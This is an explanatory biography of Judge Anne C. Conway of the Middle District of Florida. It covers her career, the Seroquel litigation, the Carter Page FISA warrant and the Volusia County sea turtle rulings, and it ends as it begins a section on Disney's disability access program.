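# The Career and Notable Rulings of Judge Anne C. Conway

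## Who is Anne Conway, and how did she become a federal judge?

Anne Callaghan Conway, born in 1950, is a United States district judge in the Middle District of Florida, a federal trial court whose district includes Orlando, Tampa and Jacksonville. President George H. W. Bush appointed her in 1991. She was chief judge from 2008 to 2015, which meant she also ran the court's administration. Since then she has had senior status, a form of semi-retirement in which federal judges may keep hearing cases. From 2016 to 2023 she also sat on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on government requests for national-security surveillance. Outside Florida she is known mostly for *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In May 2025, at an early stage of that case, she declined to hold that an AI chatbot's output counts as speech under the First Amendment.

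She issued that ruling after more than thirty years on the bench. Her earlier cases involved subjects as different as nesting sea turtles and a Hollywood film. These rulings are easier to read correctly if you know what a district judge decides and when.

### What a district judge does

District courts are the general trial courts of the federal system. Every state has at least one and some have as many as four, according to *President Bush's Judicial Nominations During the 101st and 102nd Congresses* (Rutkus, 1993), a report for the Congressional Research Service. Florida has three: Northern, Middle and Southern.

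A single district judge usually handles a civil case from start to finish. The judge sets the schedule, resolves disputes over evidence, rules on motions (the parties' written requests) and presides over any trial. Most civil cases settle or end before trial when the judge grants a motion, so a district judge's reputation rests largely on written orders about motions. Three kinds of motion account for most of Conway's known rulings.

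Near the start of a lawsuit, after the plaintiff has filed a complaint setting out what the defendant allegedly did, the defendant may file a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they amount to a plausible legal claim. If a complaint alleges that a driver ran a red light, for example, the judge assumes that the driver did. Denying the motion therefore lets the plaintiff go on to collect evidence, without deciding what happened. A defendant may also argue, at this point or later, that the plaintiff lacks standing, meaning an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. If the plaintiff lacks standing, the court has no power to decide the dispute, however strong the claim.

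A preliminary injunction is a temporary order to do something, or stop doing it, while a case is pending. To get one, a party must show that it will probably win the case, that it will suffer harm in the meantime that money cannot easily repair, that this harm outweighs the burden on the other side, and that the order would not damage the public interest. The judge often has to decide this quickly and with limited evidence. The ruling is therefore a prediction, and the judge can reach a different conclusion once there is more evidence.

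Summary judgment is a decision without trial, made after the two sides have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses under oath. The judge may grant it only when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter. The judge reads that evidence in the light most favorable to the side opposing the motion and leaves the choice between believable witnesses to a jury. If the judge denies a defendant's motion, the case goes to trial unless the parties settle.

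The losing side can appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, which reviews federal district courts in Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Appeals judges normally sit in panels of three. They hear no witnesses and rely on the record from the district court. They owe the district judge no deference on pure questions of law, which include most dismissals and summary judgments. They defer more to a decision to grant or refuse an injunction, but can overturn it if the judge misread the law, got the facts clearly wrong or weighed the matter unreasonably. The panel can affirm the ruling, reverse it, or vacate (cancel) it and send the case back for reconsideration. If the answer depends on unsettled state law, the panel can ask the state's supreme court to resolve the question. The US Supreme Court may then take the case, but it chooses which cases to hear and declines most requests.

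A party must usually wait for the final judgment before appealing. The exceptions include injunctions and many rulings on public officials' claims that they are immune from suit. A party cannot immediately appeal an ordinary refusal to dismiss a case, so if the parties then settle, no higher court reviews the ruling. A district judge's opinion does not bind other judges, though they may follow it if it persuades them. A published Eleventh Circuit decision binds every district court in the circuit's three states.

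### Education and clerkship

Conway earned her bachelor's degree from John Carroll University in 1972 and her law degree from the University of Florida in 1975, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Conway, Anne C*, the official record of her career. Lynch's *Hon. Anne Conway*, a Federal Bar Association magazine profile written early in her time as chief judge, gives the fullest account of what she did in those years. Lynch, an Orlando lawyer who had clerked in the Middle District, writes warmly about Conway and relies partly on her recollections, so the profile is more useful for facts than for judgments of her.

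She graduated with honors and was an executive editor of the law review, a student-edited journal of legal scholarship. The summer 1975 masthead of the University of Florida Law Review (1975) lists her as one of twelve executive editors under the editor-in-chief, Jacqueline R. Griffin. The ordinary board members included Steven D. Merryday, who would follow Conway as chief judge of the Middle District forty years later, and Ursula Mancusi-Ungaro, who became a federal judge in the Southern District of Florida. Bush nominated all three between July and November 1991.

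Conway also interned with the Legal Aid Society, which gives free legal help to people who cannot afford a lawyer, and was one of the first research assistants at the law school's Center for Governmental Responsibility. The center opened in 1972 with money from the McIntosh Foundation, and its original task, Lynch writes, was to study President Richard Nixon's decision to cut funding for housing and civil rights programs. Her work there involved a then-current constitutional dispute over how far a president may go in withholding money for programs that Congress has set up. Conway later received the McIntosh Foundation Award, which *Anne Callaghan Conway*, her biography on the legal directory site Justia, attributes to her work for the center.

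From 1975 to 1977, Conway was a law clerk to Judge John A. Reed Jr. of the Middle District of Florida, the court she joined as a judge in 1991. Law clerks, usually recent law graduates, research the legal questions in a judge's cases and often draft orders. Reed had served on a Florida state appeals court before President Nixon appointed him to the federal trial court in 1973.

Conway seems to have wanted to be a judge even before the clerkship. She told Lynch that other students watched the television lawyer Perry Mason and wanted to be him, but "I always wanted to be the judge." Her two years with Reed added a preference for the trial court. A district judge meets the parties to a dispute, while an appeals judge sees the lawyers only occasionally and the parties hardly ever. Conway was recalling this three decades later, when she was already a judge, but her next career moves fit her account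 reasonably well.

### Private practice, 1978 to 1991

She practiced law in Orlando for the next thirteen years, at three firms. The first, Young, Turnbull & Linscott, hired her as an associate, a salaried lawyer without a share in the firm. She was there only briefly and had left by June 1978.

Her second firm was Wells, Gattis & Hallowes. Lynch spells the middle name "Gettis", but the correct spelling is "Gattis", as it appears in an interview that Charles T. Wells, one of the founders, gave to the local-history site Orlando Memory. Wells had been a trial lawyer at the US Justice Department and then at Maguire, Voorhis and Wells, an established Orlando firm. He and two other trial lawyers left to set up their own practice in January 1976, little more than two years before Conway arrived. Wells stayed until 1994, when he joined the Florida Supreme Court, and he was its chief justice during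 the litigation over the 2000 presidential election.

According to Lynch, Conway got a great deal of trial work because her litigation firm was small. She became a partner in 1981, three years after joining. But she did not get much federal work, which had been her aim since the clerkship.

Conway then moved to a larger firm, Carlton, Fields, Ward, Emmanuel, Smith & Cutler (now Carlton Fields), where she handled a number of federal cases. She stayed for nearly ten years, seven of them as a shareholder, roughly the equivalent of a partner. Lynch does not name any client or case from her thirteen years in practice. One of the firm's biggest clients was the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits and routinely brought its claims in federal court, according to a Federal Bar Association (2015) profile of Mary Scriven, another Carlton Fields lawyer who became a Middle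 District judge. The profile mentions Conway as Scriven's colleague but not as the agency's lawyer, so it is unclear whether she handled any of those cases.

While at Carlton Fields, Conway served on the District Court Rules Committee and as an arbitrator on the Middle District's arbitration panel. In court-run arbitration of this kind, a lawyer acts much like a judge, hearing a shortened version of a civil dispute and making an award, though a party that dislikes the award can normally still insist on a trial.

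Lynch says this decade led directly to Conway's appointment. Having clerked in the court, tried cases and sat as an arbitrator, she was certainly a plausible candidate, but plenty of lawyers with similar experience never become judges. Presidents usually pay close attention to the wishes of the state's senators when choosing district judges, and Lynch does not identify who put Conway's name forward. Two lawyers who had worked with her in practice followed her to the court and became career law clerks in her chambers.

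### Nomination and confirmation

Under the Constitution, the president nominates district judges and the Senate decides whether to confirm them. The Senate Judiciary Committee first holds a hearing and votes on whether to send the nomination to the full Senate. If the Senate approves, the president signs a commission, which formally grants the office. The judge then serves "during good Behaviour", which in practice means for life unless the judge resigns, retires or is impeached and removed.

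The committee could block a nomination. In April 1991 it had refused to advance another Florida nominee, Kenneth Ryskamp, Bush's choice for the Eleventh Circuit. A motion to recommend him failed by eight votes to six, and a motion to send his name forward without a recommendation failed on a tie.

Conway's seat became vacant when George C. Carr died in January 1990. Bush nominated her eighteen months later, on July 24, 1991. Nine days after that, the Senate was about to leave for its August recess. Senate rules require pending nominations to go back to the president when the Senate recesses for more than thirty days, but the Senate agreed to waive the rule for every pending district court nominee except one. This kept 33 nominations pending, including Conway's.

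Bush named seven district court nominees on July 24, and Rutkus's table shows that Conway was the last of them to be confirmed. The first, Stewart Dalzell of Pennsylvania, had a hearing within a week and was confirmed by mid-September. Conway's hearing was on November 14. The committee had spent much of September and part of October on Clarence Thomas's nomination to the Supreme Court, which may explain some of the delay, but not all of it, since the committee still held hearings for district court nominees on September 26 and October 2. Nothing in the dates points to opposition. Conway was one of five district court nominees who had hearings that day, which suggests a routine session.

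The committee reported her nomination on November 21, and the Senate confirmed her the same day. It acted by voice vote or unanimous consent, its normal practice for district judges at the time, so there is no tally of senators for and against her. She received her commission on November 25. The American Bar Association, the national lawyers' organization, rated nominees in those years as well qualified, qualified or not qualified, but neither Rutkus nor the Federal Judicial Center gives her rating.

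Conway's confirmation took four months, compared with five weeks between May and June for two other Middle District nominees that year, Harvey Schlesinger and Ralph Nimmons. Other nominees were never confirmed. The Senate returned 44 of the 147 district court nominations that Bush made in 1991 and 1992. One of the 44 was Thomas Sholts's nomination to the Southern District of Florida, which Bush made two days after Conway's and which never got a hearing.

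Conway was first assigned to the court's Tampa division, across the state from the city where she had practiced. She transferred to Orlando in August 1992.

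## What posts has she held since 1991, and what did they involve?

Conway was a district judge for more than sixteen years before she became chief judge. She has continued to do trial work in every post she has held since then.

### Chief judge, 2008 to 2015

Conway became chief judge of her district court in August 2008, at the age of 58, succeeding Patricia Fawsett. Under 28 U.S.C. § 136, the post goes to the longest-serving active judge who is under 65, has served for at least a year and has not been chief judge before. Judges do not vote on the appointment, so it was not a measure of her colleagues' opinion of her. The term is seven years, and a chief judge must normally step down at 70. Conway's term would have ended in late August 2015, but she stepped down about three weeks early to take senior status. Steven Merryday, who had been on the law review with her, succeeded her.

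A chief judge still hears cases and cannot tell other judges how to decide theirs. The administrative duties include managing the court's budget and staff and making sure the court follows its rules for dividing cases among judges. The Middle District has five divisions, based in Jacksonville, Ocala, Orlando, Tampa and Fort Myers, and most are larger than many entire federal districts, according to Lynch.

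Conway planned to visit all five divisions early in her term. She also wanted judges and staff to do more in their communities, because she thought the public undervalued the courts as an equal branch of government. Her fellow judge John Antoon expected her to help the court keep up with its growing caseload. All this comes from Lynch's profile, which appeared nine months after Conway took over and so covers her plans but not their results. The only committee work Lynch mentions dates from Conway's years in practice.

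### Her courtroom practice

Lynch describes Conway as strict about the rules, especially about case management orders and pretrial statements. Case management orders set the deadlines for a lawsuit, such as when each side must hand over documents, name its experts and file its motions. In pretrial statements, the lawyers set out what they intend to present at trial. Conway made opposing lawyers hold their first pretrial conference in person, not by telephone or email, because she thought this made them more professional and more civil to one another. She also said that the court would treat lawyers well if they treated it well.

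Conway also wrote two articles for *Litigation*, a magazine for trial lawyers, about her time on the bench. "First Impressions" appeared in 1993, two years after her appointment, and "Last Impressions" in 2002.

### The Seroquel litigation

The biggest test of her case management began in 2006. When people across the country sue over the same product, their cases tend to involve the same company documents and scientific questions. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a group of seven federal judges, can send such cases to one district judge for all pretrial work. That judge then supervises the exchange of evidence once, which saves dozens of other judges from doing it separately. Any case that survives the pretrial stage must return to its home court for trial, unless the parties agree otherwise.

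In July 2006 the panel sent the Middle District 92 lawsuits over Seroquel, AstraZeneca's antipsychotic drug. Most plaintiffs alleged that the drug had given them diabetes. More cases kept arriving, including some about other conditions. In April 2008 the panel added two about neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs. Heyburn, the panel's chairman, noted that Conway already had similar claims and could suggest sending these two back early if they did not fit (*In re Seroquel Products Liability Litigation*, 2008).

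The litigation became the largest of its kind in the district's history, and Chief Justice John Roberts mentioned it in his 2007 report on the federal courts. Lynch put it at more than 6,200 filings in May 2009. The total was higher at one point, when AstraZeneca's *Motion and Supporting Memorandum of Law Requesting Schedule for Case-Specific Discovery* counted nearly 7,200 cases. The company argued there that the court could not handle so many efficiently if it shielded the plaintiffs from questions about their individual claims.

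The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida managed these numbers in part through *In re Seroquel Products Liability Litigation*, a case management order from January 2007. Over objections from both sides, the court adopted terms recommended by David Baker, a magistrate judge (a judge who assists the district judges, often with pretrial work). The order split up lawsuits that had grouped many plaintiffs together, so that nearly every plaintiff had a separate case and had to pay a filing fee or ask the court to waive it.

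Each plaintiff then had to complete a fact sheet and supply supporting documents. At least 500 had to do this, or temporarily drop their claims, by the end of January 2007. The rest followed in monthly batches until June. If a fact sheet was ten days late, AstraZeneca would send a warning, and twenty days after that it could submit an order dismissing the case. The plaintiff then had ten business days to show that the fact sheet had arrived. A plaintiff who let sixty days pass after the dismissal could lose the claim permanently.

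AstraZeneca also had deadlines. It had to start with the files of eight employees and then work through about 70 others, trying to follow the order the plaintiffs requested. But the plaintiffs could not make wider demands for evidence until they had delivered a total of 2,500 completed fact sheets. This was hard on their lawyers, some of whom had to collect the sheets from thousands of clients, but it let both sides learn fairly early how many claims had any support.

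#### The test cases

The court chose several cases to go to trial first. Lawyers call these bellwethers, because the results help both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth. Herrmann (2009), on a law blog that sides with drug companies, reported that only two were left by January 2009. The plaintiffs were Linda Guinn and David Haller, both from Florida.

Each plaintiff had to prove that Seroquel can cause diabetes (general causation) and that it had caused the plaintiff's own diabetes (specific causation). Conway assumed there was enough evidence of general causation to go to a jury, and decided both cases on specific causation.

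Proving specific causation required an expert. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, a federal judge must check that an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears the opinion. The judge can ask whether anyone can test the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers and whether specialists generally accept it.

Guinn's expert, Dr. Jennifer Marks, believed that Seroquel had made Guinn gain weight and that the extra weight had brought on diabetes sooner. Guinn gained about 40 pounds while taking the drug. However, her weight had risen and fallen sharply for years, and her highest recorded weights before, during and after treatment were 208, 205 and 206 pounds. Marks acknowledged that Seroquel does not cause weight gain in about two-thirds of the patients who take it. She knew of no way to tell whether the drug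 was responsible in Guinn's case, and she thought Guinn would probably have developed diabetes without it.

In *Guinn v. AstraZeneca Pharm. LP* (2009), Conway excluded Marks's opinion because it had no scientific method behind it, and granted AstraZeneca summary judgment. She also found that even if a jury heard Marks, it could not reasonably find for Guinn. This second question was harder because Florida law was unclear about injuries with several causes. One reading let a plaintiff use a looser "substantial factor" test only if each cause was enough to produce the injury alone, while another required only that the drug had contributed substantially alongside other causes. Conway did not choose between them because she found that Guinn's evidence failed under both.

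Haller lost a week later. According to a second post by Herrmann (2009), that order was issued on February 6 and ran 68 pages, compared with 15 for Guinn's. Much of the detail in *Haller v. AstraZeneca Pharmaceuticals LP* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2009) concerns one expert, Dr. Brian Tulloch. He blamed Seroquel for a 21-pound weight gain, but he measured the gain from a weight recorded almost two years before Haller started the drug. He did not know Haller's weight when treatment began, and he agreed that Haller had lost weight during the first year and a half. Conway excluded Tulloch and a second expert, the psychiatrist Jack Abramson, which left Haller without evidence of specific causation.

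These were important but limited wins for AstraZeneca. Conway stressed that the Guinn ruling was only about Florida law and Guinn's own facts, and that other plaintiffs might do better. If she had ruled that nobody could show that Seroquel causes diabetes, the other diabetes claims would have been in serious trouble too.

Guinn appealed, and in April 2010 a three-judge panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit affirmed both the exclusion of her expert and the summary judgment in *Guinn v. AstraZeneca Pharmaceuticals LP* (2010). Guinn argued that Marks had used differential diagnosis, an accepted method in which a doctor lists the possible causes of a condition and eliminates them one by one. The panel agreed that the method can be reliable. An expert need not rule out every other cause, but must seriously consider whether one of them could be the whole explanation. Marks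 had not done that and had relied heavily on timing, but one event following another is usually weak evidence that the first caused the second.

#### Settlement

In November 2009, Conway still had about 6,000 cases and said she would recommend sending them back to their home courts for possible trial, Feeley and Fisk reported for Bloomberg in *AstraZeneca Judge to Urge Return of Seroquel Cases to Courts*. AstraZeneca wanted to send back only about 60, as further test cases. The plaintiffs' lawyers wanted them all returned starting in December, and said the company's plan would offer its lawyers "lifetime employment." In AstraZeneca's favor, Conway agreed to ask the other judges to delay trials until she had ruled on 54 cases from Alabama and Florida. The company had already spent $623 million on its legal defense.

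She also ordered both sides to meet a mediator. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation and Federal Judicial Center's *Ten Steps to Better Case Management* (2009), a guide for judges in her position, recommends encouraging mediation early. Conway's order came late, more than three years after the first cases arrived, but it seems to have worked. By August 2010, AstraZeneca had provisional agreements with about 17,500 people for roughly $198 million, an average of about $11,000 each, and it credited court-ordered mediation (AstraZeneca, 2010). The talks covered state as well as federal claims, so these figures are not limited to Conway's cases.

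Conway then changed course and, on August 30, 2010, asked the panel to wait before sending the cases home, because returning them then "would likely disrupt the settlement dialog," according to *AstraZeneca Given More Time to Settle 6,000 Seroquel Lawsuits* (2010). The panel canceled its orders about a week later. By July 2011, AstraZeneca had settled nearly all the US claims, including many of those in Florida, though some plaintiffs in California courts were still holding out, according to Shrestha's *AstraZeneca Settles Bulk Of Seroquel Diabetes Claims* (2011). Of 28,700 claims, 250 remained, according to BioSpace's *AstraZeneca PLC Resolves Most Seroquel Suits for $647 Million*.

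It is hard to say how much of this was Conway's doing. The two test cases showed how hard it would be to prove that the drug had harmed a particular patient, which probably made the plaintiffs more willing to settle. The prospect of thousands of trials around the country gave AstraZeneca a reason to settle too.

### Senior status since 2015

Conway took senior status on August 1, 2015, two days after she turned 65. Under 28 U.S.C. § 371, a federal judge can do so at 65 with fifteen years' service. Conway had served for more than twenty-three years, so she left active service almost as soon as the law allowed.

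Senior judges can choose to hear fewer cases, but to keep getting the same pay raises as active judges, they must normally do at least as much work each year as an average active judge does in three months. Senior status mainly affects the court by letting the president appoint a successor while the senior judge keeps working, so the court can have more judges than seats.

Replacing Conway took three years. President Donald Trump nominated William Jung, a Tampa lawyer, to her seat in December 2017, and the Senate confirmed him on September 6, 2018. The Federal Judicial Center's *Jung, William Frederic* lists two earlier nominations to the Middle District, in July 2008 and April 2016, neither of which got a Senate vote.

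Conway kept hearing cases after taking senior status, and she ruled in *Garcia* almost ten years later, in May 2025. The Federal Judicial Center gives no end date for her senior service, but a senior judge can hold the office without hearing cases, so its record doesn't show whether she is still hearing them in late 2026.

### The surveillance court, 2016 to 2023

Conway served the maximum seven years on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, from May 19, 2016 to May 18, 2023, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*. Congress created the court in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). The Chief Justice chooses its eleven members from the country's district judges, without Senate confirmation. Members keep their ordinary judgeships and take turns handling the surveillance court's work.

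That work is very different from a trial judge's. When the FBI wants to monitor someone, an agent swears to the facts in a written application and a senior Justice Department official approves it. A judge then decides whether those facts give probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds, to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The target does not know about the application and has no lawyer to challenge it. A criminal wiretap also starts this way, but a defendant may be able to contest it later. By late 2019, no FISA order had ever faced that kind of challenge, according to the Justice Department inspector general's Senate testimony, *DOJ OIG FISA Report* (Horowitz, 2019).

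#### The Carter Page warrant

Conway's best-known order from this court concerned Carter Page, a former foreign policy adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The FBI suspected Page of acting as a Russian agent and obtained four successive orders to monitor him, each from a different judge. Rosemary Collyer approved the first in October 2016, Michael Mosman the second in January 2017 and Conway the third in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Carter W. Page*. The fourth followed in June. Conway signed her order, *Primary Order and Warrant, In re Carter W. Page, a U.S. Person* (2017), docket number 17-375, on April 7. It allowed electronic surveillance and physical searches until June 30.

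In July 2018 the government released redacted versions of the applications, which relied partly on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose research Trump's political opponents had paid for. Andrew McCarthy, a former federal prosecutor, said on Fox News that people "should be looking at the judges who signed off on this stuff," as well as at the officials who had applied. Trump repeated the remark on Twitter that day, according to FPRI's *Outfoxed* (2018), an article by the think tank Foreign Policy Research Institute that disputed such criticism. FPRI's *The Carter Page FISA Applications* (2018) argued that the FBI had good grounds for suspicion apart from Steele's reports, and that each application had discussed his reliability in a long footnote. It also pointed out that Republican presidents had appointed all four judges.

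That defense of the applications looked much weaker after the inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported in December 2019. His office found seven significant errors or omissions in the first application and seventeen by the last. In one of the most serious, the FBI left out of all three renewal applications, including Conway's, that it had interviewed Steele's main source in January 2017 and been given reason to doubt the reports. None of the applications explained that Page had been in contact with another US agency for years and had told it about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. The errors and omissions made the case against Page look stronger than it was. Horowitz did not say whether the judges would have refused the orders if they had known.

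The Justice Department concluded that by the time of Conway's order, if not earlier, there was not enough evidence to establish probable cause. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, in its *Order Regarding Handling and Disposition of Information* (2020), understood this to mean that the government regarded the third and fourth authorizations as invalid. The government took no position on the first two, but agreed to sequester everything it had collected under all four.

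None of this shows that Conway misjudged the application in front of her. The law required her to decide on the facts the government supplied, and the government had left out important ones. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court made this point in *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* (2019), writing that the government has a "heightened duty of candor" because no one appears for the other side, and that the court cannot do its job properly without complete and accurate information. Collyer, who signed that order as presiding judge, had approved the first Page application, so this defense was not entirely neutral.

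McCarthy's criticism still has some merit. A FISA judge can ask the government for more information before deciding, and the applications did disclose questions about Steele, so it is fair to ask whether Conway and the other judges pressed the government hard enough on those questions. But the applications left out most of what Horowitz found, and it is hard to see how she could have known to ask about it.

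Conway also sat on the Alien Terrorist Removal Court from 2017 to 2022, according to the Federal Judicial Center. Under the 1996 statute that created the court, the Chief Justice likewise chooses its five judges. They decide, partly on classified evidence, whether to deport noncitizens whom the government accuses of terrorism, but the government has never brought a case there.

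## How did she rule on sea turtles, disabled park visitors and a police shooting?

Conway ultimately ruled for a Florida county, Disney and a sheriff's deputy, the defendants in three of her best-known civil cases. The Eleventh Circuit sent the county's and Disney's cases back to her before her final rulings in their favor. It let her ruling for the deputy stand, though some of its judges strongly objected.

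### The sea turtles of Volusia County

Volusia County, on Florida's northeast coast, has about forty miles of Atlantic shoreline and lets people drive on much of the beach. Loggerhead and green sea turtles nest on the same beach. On June 8, 1995, county residents Shirley Reynolds and Rita Alexander sued the county under the Endangered Species Act of 1973, which lets private citizens sue to stop violations. Their complaint also named the turtles as plaintiffs.

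The Act makes it illegal to "take" an endangered animal, and federal regulations extend the ban to threatened species such as the loggerhead. Congress defined "take" to include harassing, harming, wounding and killing, as well as hunting and capturing. Under the regulations, harm means actually killing or injuring wildlife, which can include damaging habitat so badly that the animals cannot breed, feed or shelter normally. Harassment includes careless acts that are likely to injure animals by disrupting their normal behavior. A person can violate the ban without intending to hurt an animal, and taking a single animal is a violation.

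From May to October, female turtles come ashore at night, bury their eggs near the dunes and return to the sea. Almost two months later, the hatchlings dig themselves out, also at night. They find the water by crawling toward the brightest light, which on a natural beach is the reflection of the night sky off the sea. If buildings and streetlights are brighter, the hatchlings crawl inland, where many die of exhaustion or dehydration and predators or cars kill others. Headlights can also mislead them. Cars also crush nests and leave ruts that trap hatchlings or lead them away from the water. Volunteers marked the nests, but the plaintiffs' expert said even careful volunteers miss about 8 percent.

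#### The 1995 injunction

Conway ruled on August 1, 1995, in *Loggerhead Turtle v. Volusia County Council* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 1995). The county argued that Reynolds and Alexander lacked standing because they wanted the cars gone for their own enjoyment and did not care about the turtles. Conway declined to look into their motives. Following a recent California decision, she held that a protected species can sue "in its own right", so the case could go ahead whatever the two women wanted. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed in 2004, holding that whales and dolphins could not sue under the Act. Whether an animal can sue rarely decides a case, since lawyers who name an animal usually name people as well, but Conway relied on it here.

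The county also said she should wait because it had applied for an incidental take permit. Such a permit allows limited accidental harm from an otherwise lawful activity if the applicant has a plan to keep the harm down. The county had applied in mid-July, about five weeks after the lawsuit began, and could not get the permit before September. Conway held that a pending application had no bearing on whether the county would take a turtle "tomorrow". The driving had gone on through seventeen years of federal protection, but she called the argument that the plaintiffs had therefore waited too long "so tenuous as to be absurd."

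Conway also held that the Endangered Species Act rules out the usual weighing of harm to each side before a preliminary injunction. She relied on *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill*, the 1978 case in which the Supreme Court stopped a costly federal dam to save the snail darter, a small fish. She did not weigh the county's economic losses or its efforts to protect the turtles, because Congress had left that balancing to the Interior Department. The plaintiffs had to show only that the Act protected the turtles and that the county was reasonably likely to take more of them.

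They managed this for some of the driving. Conway ordered the county to keep private vehicles off the beach from an hour before sunset until an hour after sunrise, and to keep all vehicles out of the "conservation zone", a strip extending thirty feet from the dunes toward the sea, where the turtles tended to nest. The county already restricted cars there, but drivers ignored the limits, especially when high tide pushed traffic up the beach. She allowed daytime driving elsewhere because the tide and the county's nightly raking seemed to smooth out most of the ruts. The order ran until November 1 and still let county vehicles with turtle-friendly headlights patrol at night.

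Conway refused to order anything about lighting, even though she found that the evidence "overwhelmingly" showed artificial light harming the turtles. She held the county responsible for the drivers it let onto the beach because it controlled access, but the plaintiffs had not tied the harm from lighting to particular lights that the county was responsible for. Some cities, including Daytona Beach, had their own authority over lighting, and the plaintiffs had not sued them.

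Conway also saw a problem with the remedy the plaintiffs sought on lighting. The county could obey the driving order just by no longer allowing the driving it covered, but on lighting the plaintiffs wanted her to make the county enforce Florida's model ordinance countywide. She knew of no authority for a federal judge to make a local government pass and enforce a particular law, and she declined to do so "without guidance from the higher courts."

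This distinction was cautious but not entirely clear-cut. Although drivers ran over the turtles, Conway held the county responsible because it had let the drivers onto the beach. The plaintiffs went on to argue that a weak lighting rule amounted to the same kind of permission.

#### Dismissal and reversal

The driving injunction stayed in force for the 1995 and 1996 nesting seasons. On July 9, 1996, Conway narrowed the lighting claim, holding that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue the county over lights in Daytona Beach, Daytona Beach Shores, Ormond Beach and New Smyrna Beach. She also refused to let them add the leatherback turtle as a plaintiff. The US Fish and Wildlife Service gave the county its permit on November 21. Conway concluded that the permit covered lighting as well as driving, and she dismissed the case on December 20.

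The plaintiffs accepted that the permit covered driving but appealed the rest. On August 3, 1998, an Eleventh Circuit panel reversed Conway on all three issues by two votes to one in *Loggerhead Turtle v. The County Council of Volusia County, Florida* (1998). Chief Judge Joseph Hatchett, who wrote the opinion, found that the permit authorized eleven types of take, all concerning vehicle access. Lighting appeared only in a separate list of measures the county had to adopt to reduce the harm. Hatchett also weakened the argument that the permit covered lighting by implication, quoting letters in which the Service and the county's lawyer agreed that the county was seeking permission for driving and had included lighting only as mitigation.

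On standing, the panel noted that the county's charter required minimum environmental standards countywide. The county had set lighting standards but exempted Daytona Beach and Daytona Beach Shores from most of them. The plaintiffs could therefore try to show that weak county rules caused the harm, although they could not blame the county for poor enforcement by Ormond Beach and New Smyrna Beach. The panel also addressed Conway's concern about the remedy, explaining that she could, for example, strike down the exemption or order the county to form a committee and propose a solution, without writing an ordinance herself.

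Conway's refusal to add the leatherback was her weakest ruling in the case. One of her reasons was that she could not find the letter giving the county the required notice of that claim, but at least two copies were in the court record. She also blamed the plaintiffs for undue delay, although they had filed their request before the deadline she had set. Appeals courts seldom overturn this kind of decision because it is largely left to the trial judge's discretion.

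Judge Paul Roney dissented, largely on Conway's reasoning. He thought it made little sense to litigate over lights that the county was already surveying and correcting under federal supervision. He had a practical point, but it does not explain why the Service left lighting off its list of authorized takes.

#### The decisions of 2000

In June 1999 the county adopted stricter lighting rules and extended them to the cities it had exempted. The plaintiffs also challenged the new rules. Volunteers had recorded 52 cases of lights disorienting turtles between May 7 and August 20 that year, and the president of the turtle patrol called the season the worst on record in her area.

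Conway ruled for the county on March 24, 2000, in *Loggerhead Turtle v. County Council of Volusia County* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2000). She accepted that lights were still harming turtles, which the county did not dispute. But she did not think the county was permitting the harm, because the new ordinance prohibited lights that illuminated the beach. In her view, the "true violators" were the people whose lights shone on the sand, and the plaintiffs had not sued them.

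Kerwin, then a law student, argued in *Loggerhead Turtle v. County Council Of Volusia County, Florida* (2001) that this was a mistake. In Kerwin's view, a county that regulates lighting gives an "implied permit" to everyone who complies, and should be liable if their lights still harm turtles. That argument would have been strong against the old rules, which let many lights in some cities stay on until 8:30 p.m. and left two cities almost unregulated, but it is weaker against an ordinance that bans lighting up the beach at all. The plaintiffs would have needed to show that lights that complied with the ordinance were harming turtles, but Conway understood their complaint to be mainly about residents who did not comply.

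The plaintiffs had also sued the Secretary of the Interior over the driving permit. Conway rejected those claims on May 17 in *Loggerhead Turtle v. County Council, Volusia County* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2000) and closed the case. A judge reviewing a federal agency's decision asks only whether the agency considered the relevant facts and explained its decision rationally. The plaintiffs said at least twelve sea turtle biologists had commented on the county's plan and none had endorsed its no-driving strips, which were thirty feet wide in some areas and fifteen in the most urban ones. Conway replied that the Service had to consider the experts' views but did not have to adopt them.

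The Service issued the permit because it had found that the county hosted roughly 3 percent or less of Florida's nesting for each of the three species, and because the plan closed almost nine more miles of beach to public driving. Still, the permit let cars closer to the dunes in urban areas than Conway's 1995 injunction had.

#### Who paid the lawyers

The plaintiffs had lost the final judgment, but they asked the county to pay their legal costs because the lawsuit had pushed it to protect turtles better. In March 2001 Conway awarded them $286,082.73 after finding that the suit was the main reason for the stricter lighting rules. Soon afterward the Supreme Court rejected this "catalyst" theory for statutes that award fees to a "prevailing party", and the county appealed.

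The Endangered Species Act has different wording and allows fees whenever a court finds them "appropriate". On September 30, 2002, an Eleventh Circuit panel held in *Loggerhead Turtle v. The County Council of Volusia County, Florida* that the catalyst theory still applied under the Act, and it affirmed the award. Otherwise, the panel reasoned, a defendant could fight for years and then change its conduct just in time to avoid paying the fees.

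Beach driving continued after the case. Volusia County applied to renew its permit, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Availability of an Amended Environmental Assessment and Receipt of an Application* (2005), and the county's updated conservation plan (2020) still provides for beach driving.

### Disney's disability access program

The Americans with Disabilities Act requires businesses that serve the public to change their usual policies for a disabled customer when the change is reasonable and necessary to give that customer access to what the business offers. Courts consider a change necessary if, without it, the customer would miss an experience like the one other customers get, even if the customer would not be shut out completely. The business can still refuse if the change would fundamentally alter what it provides.

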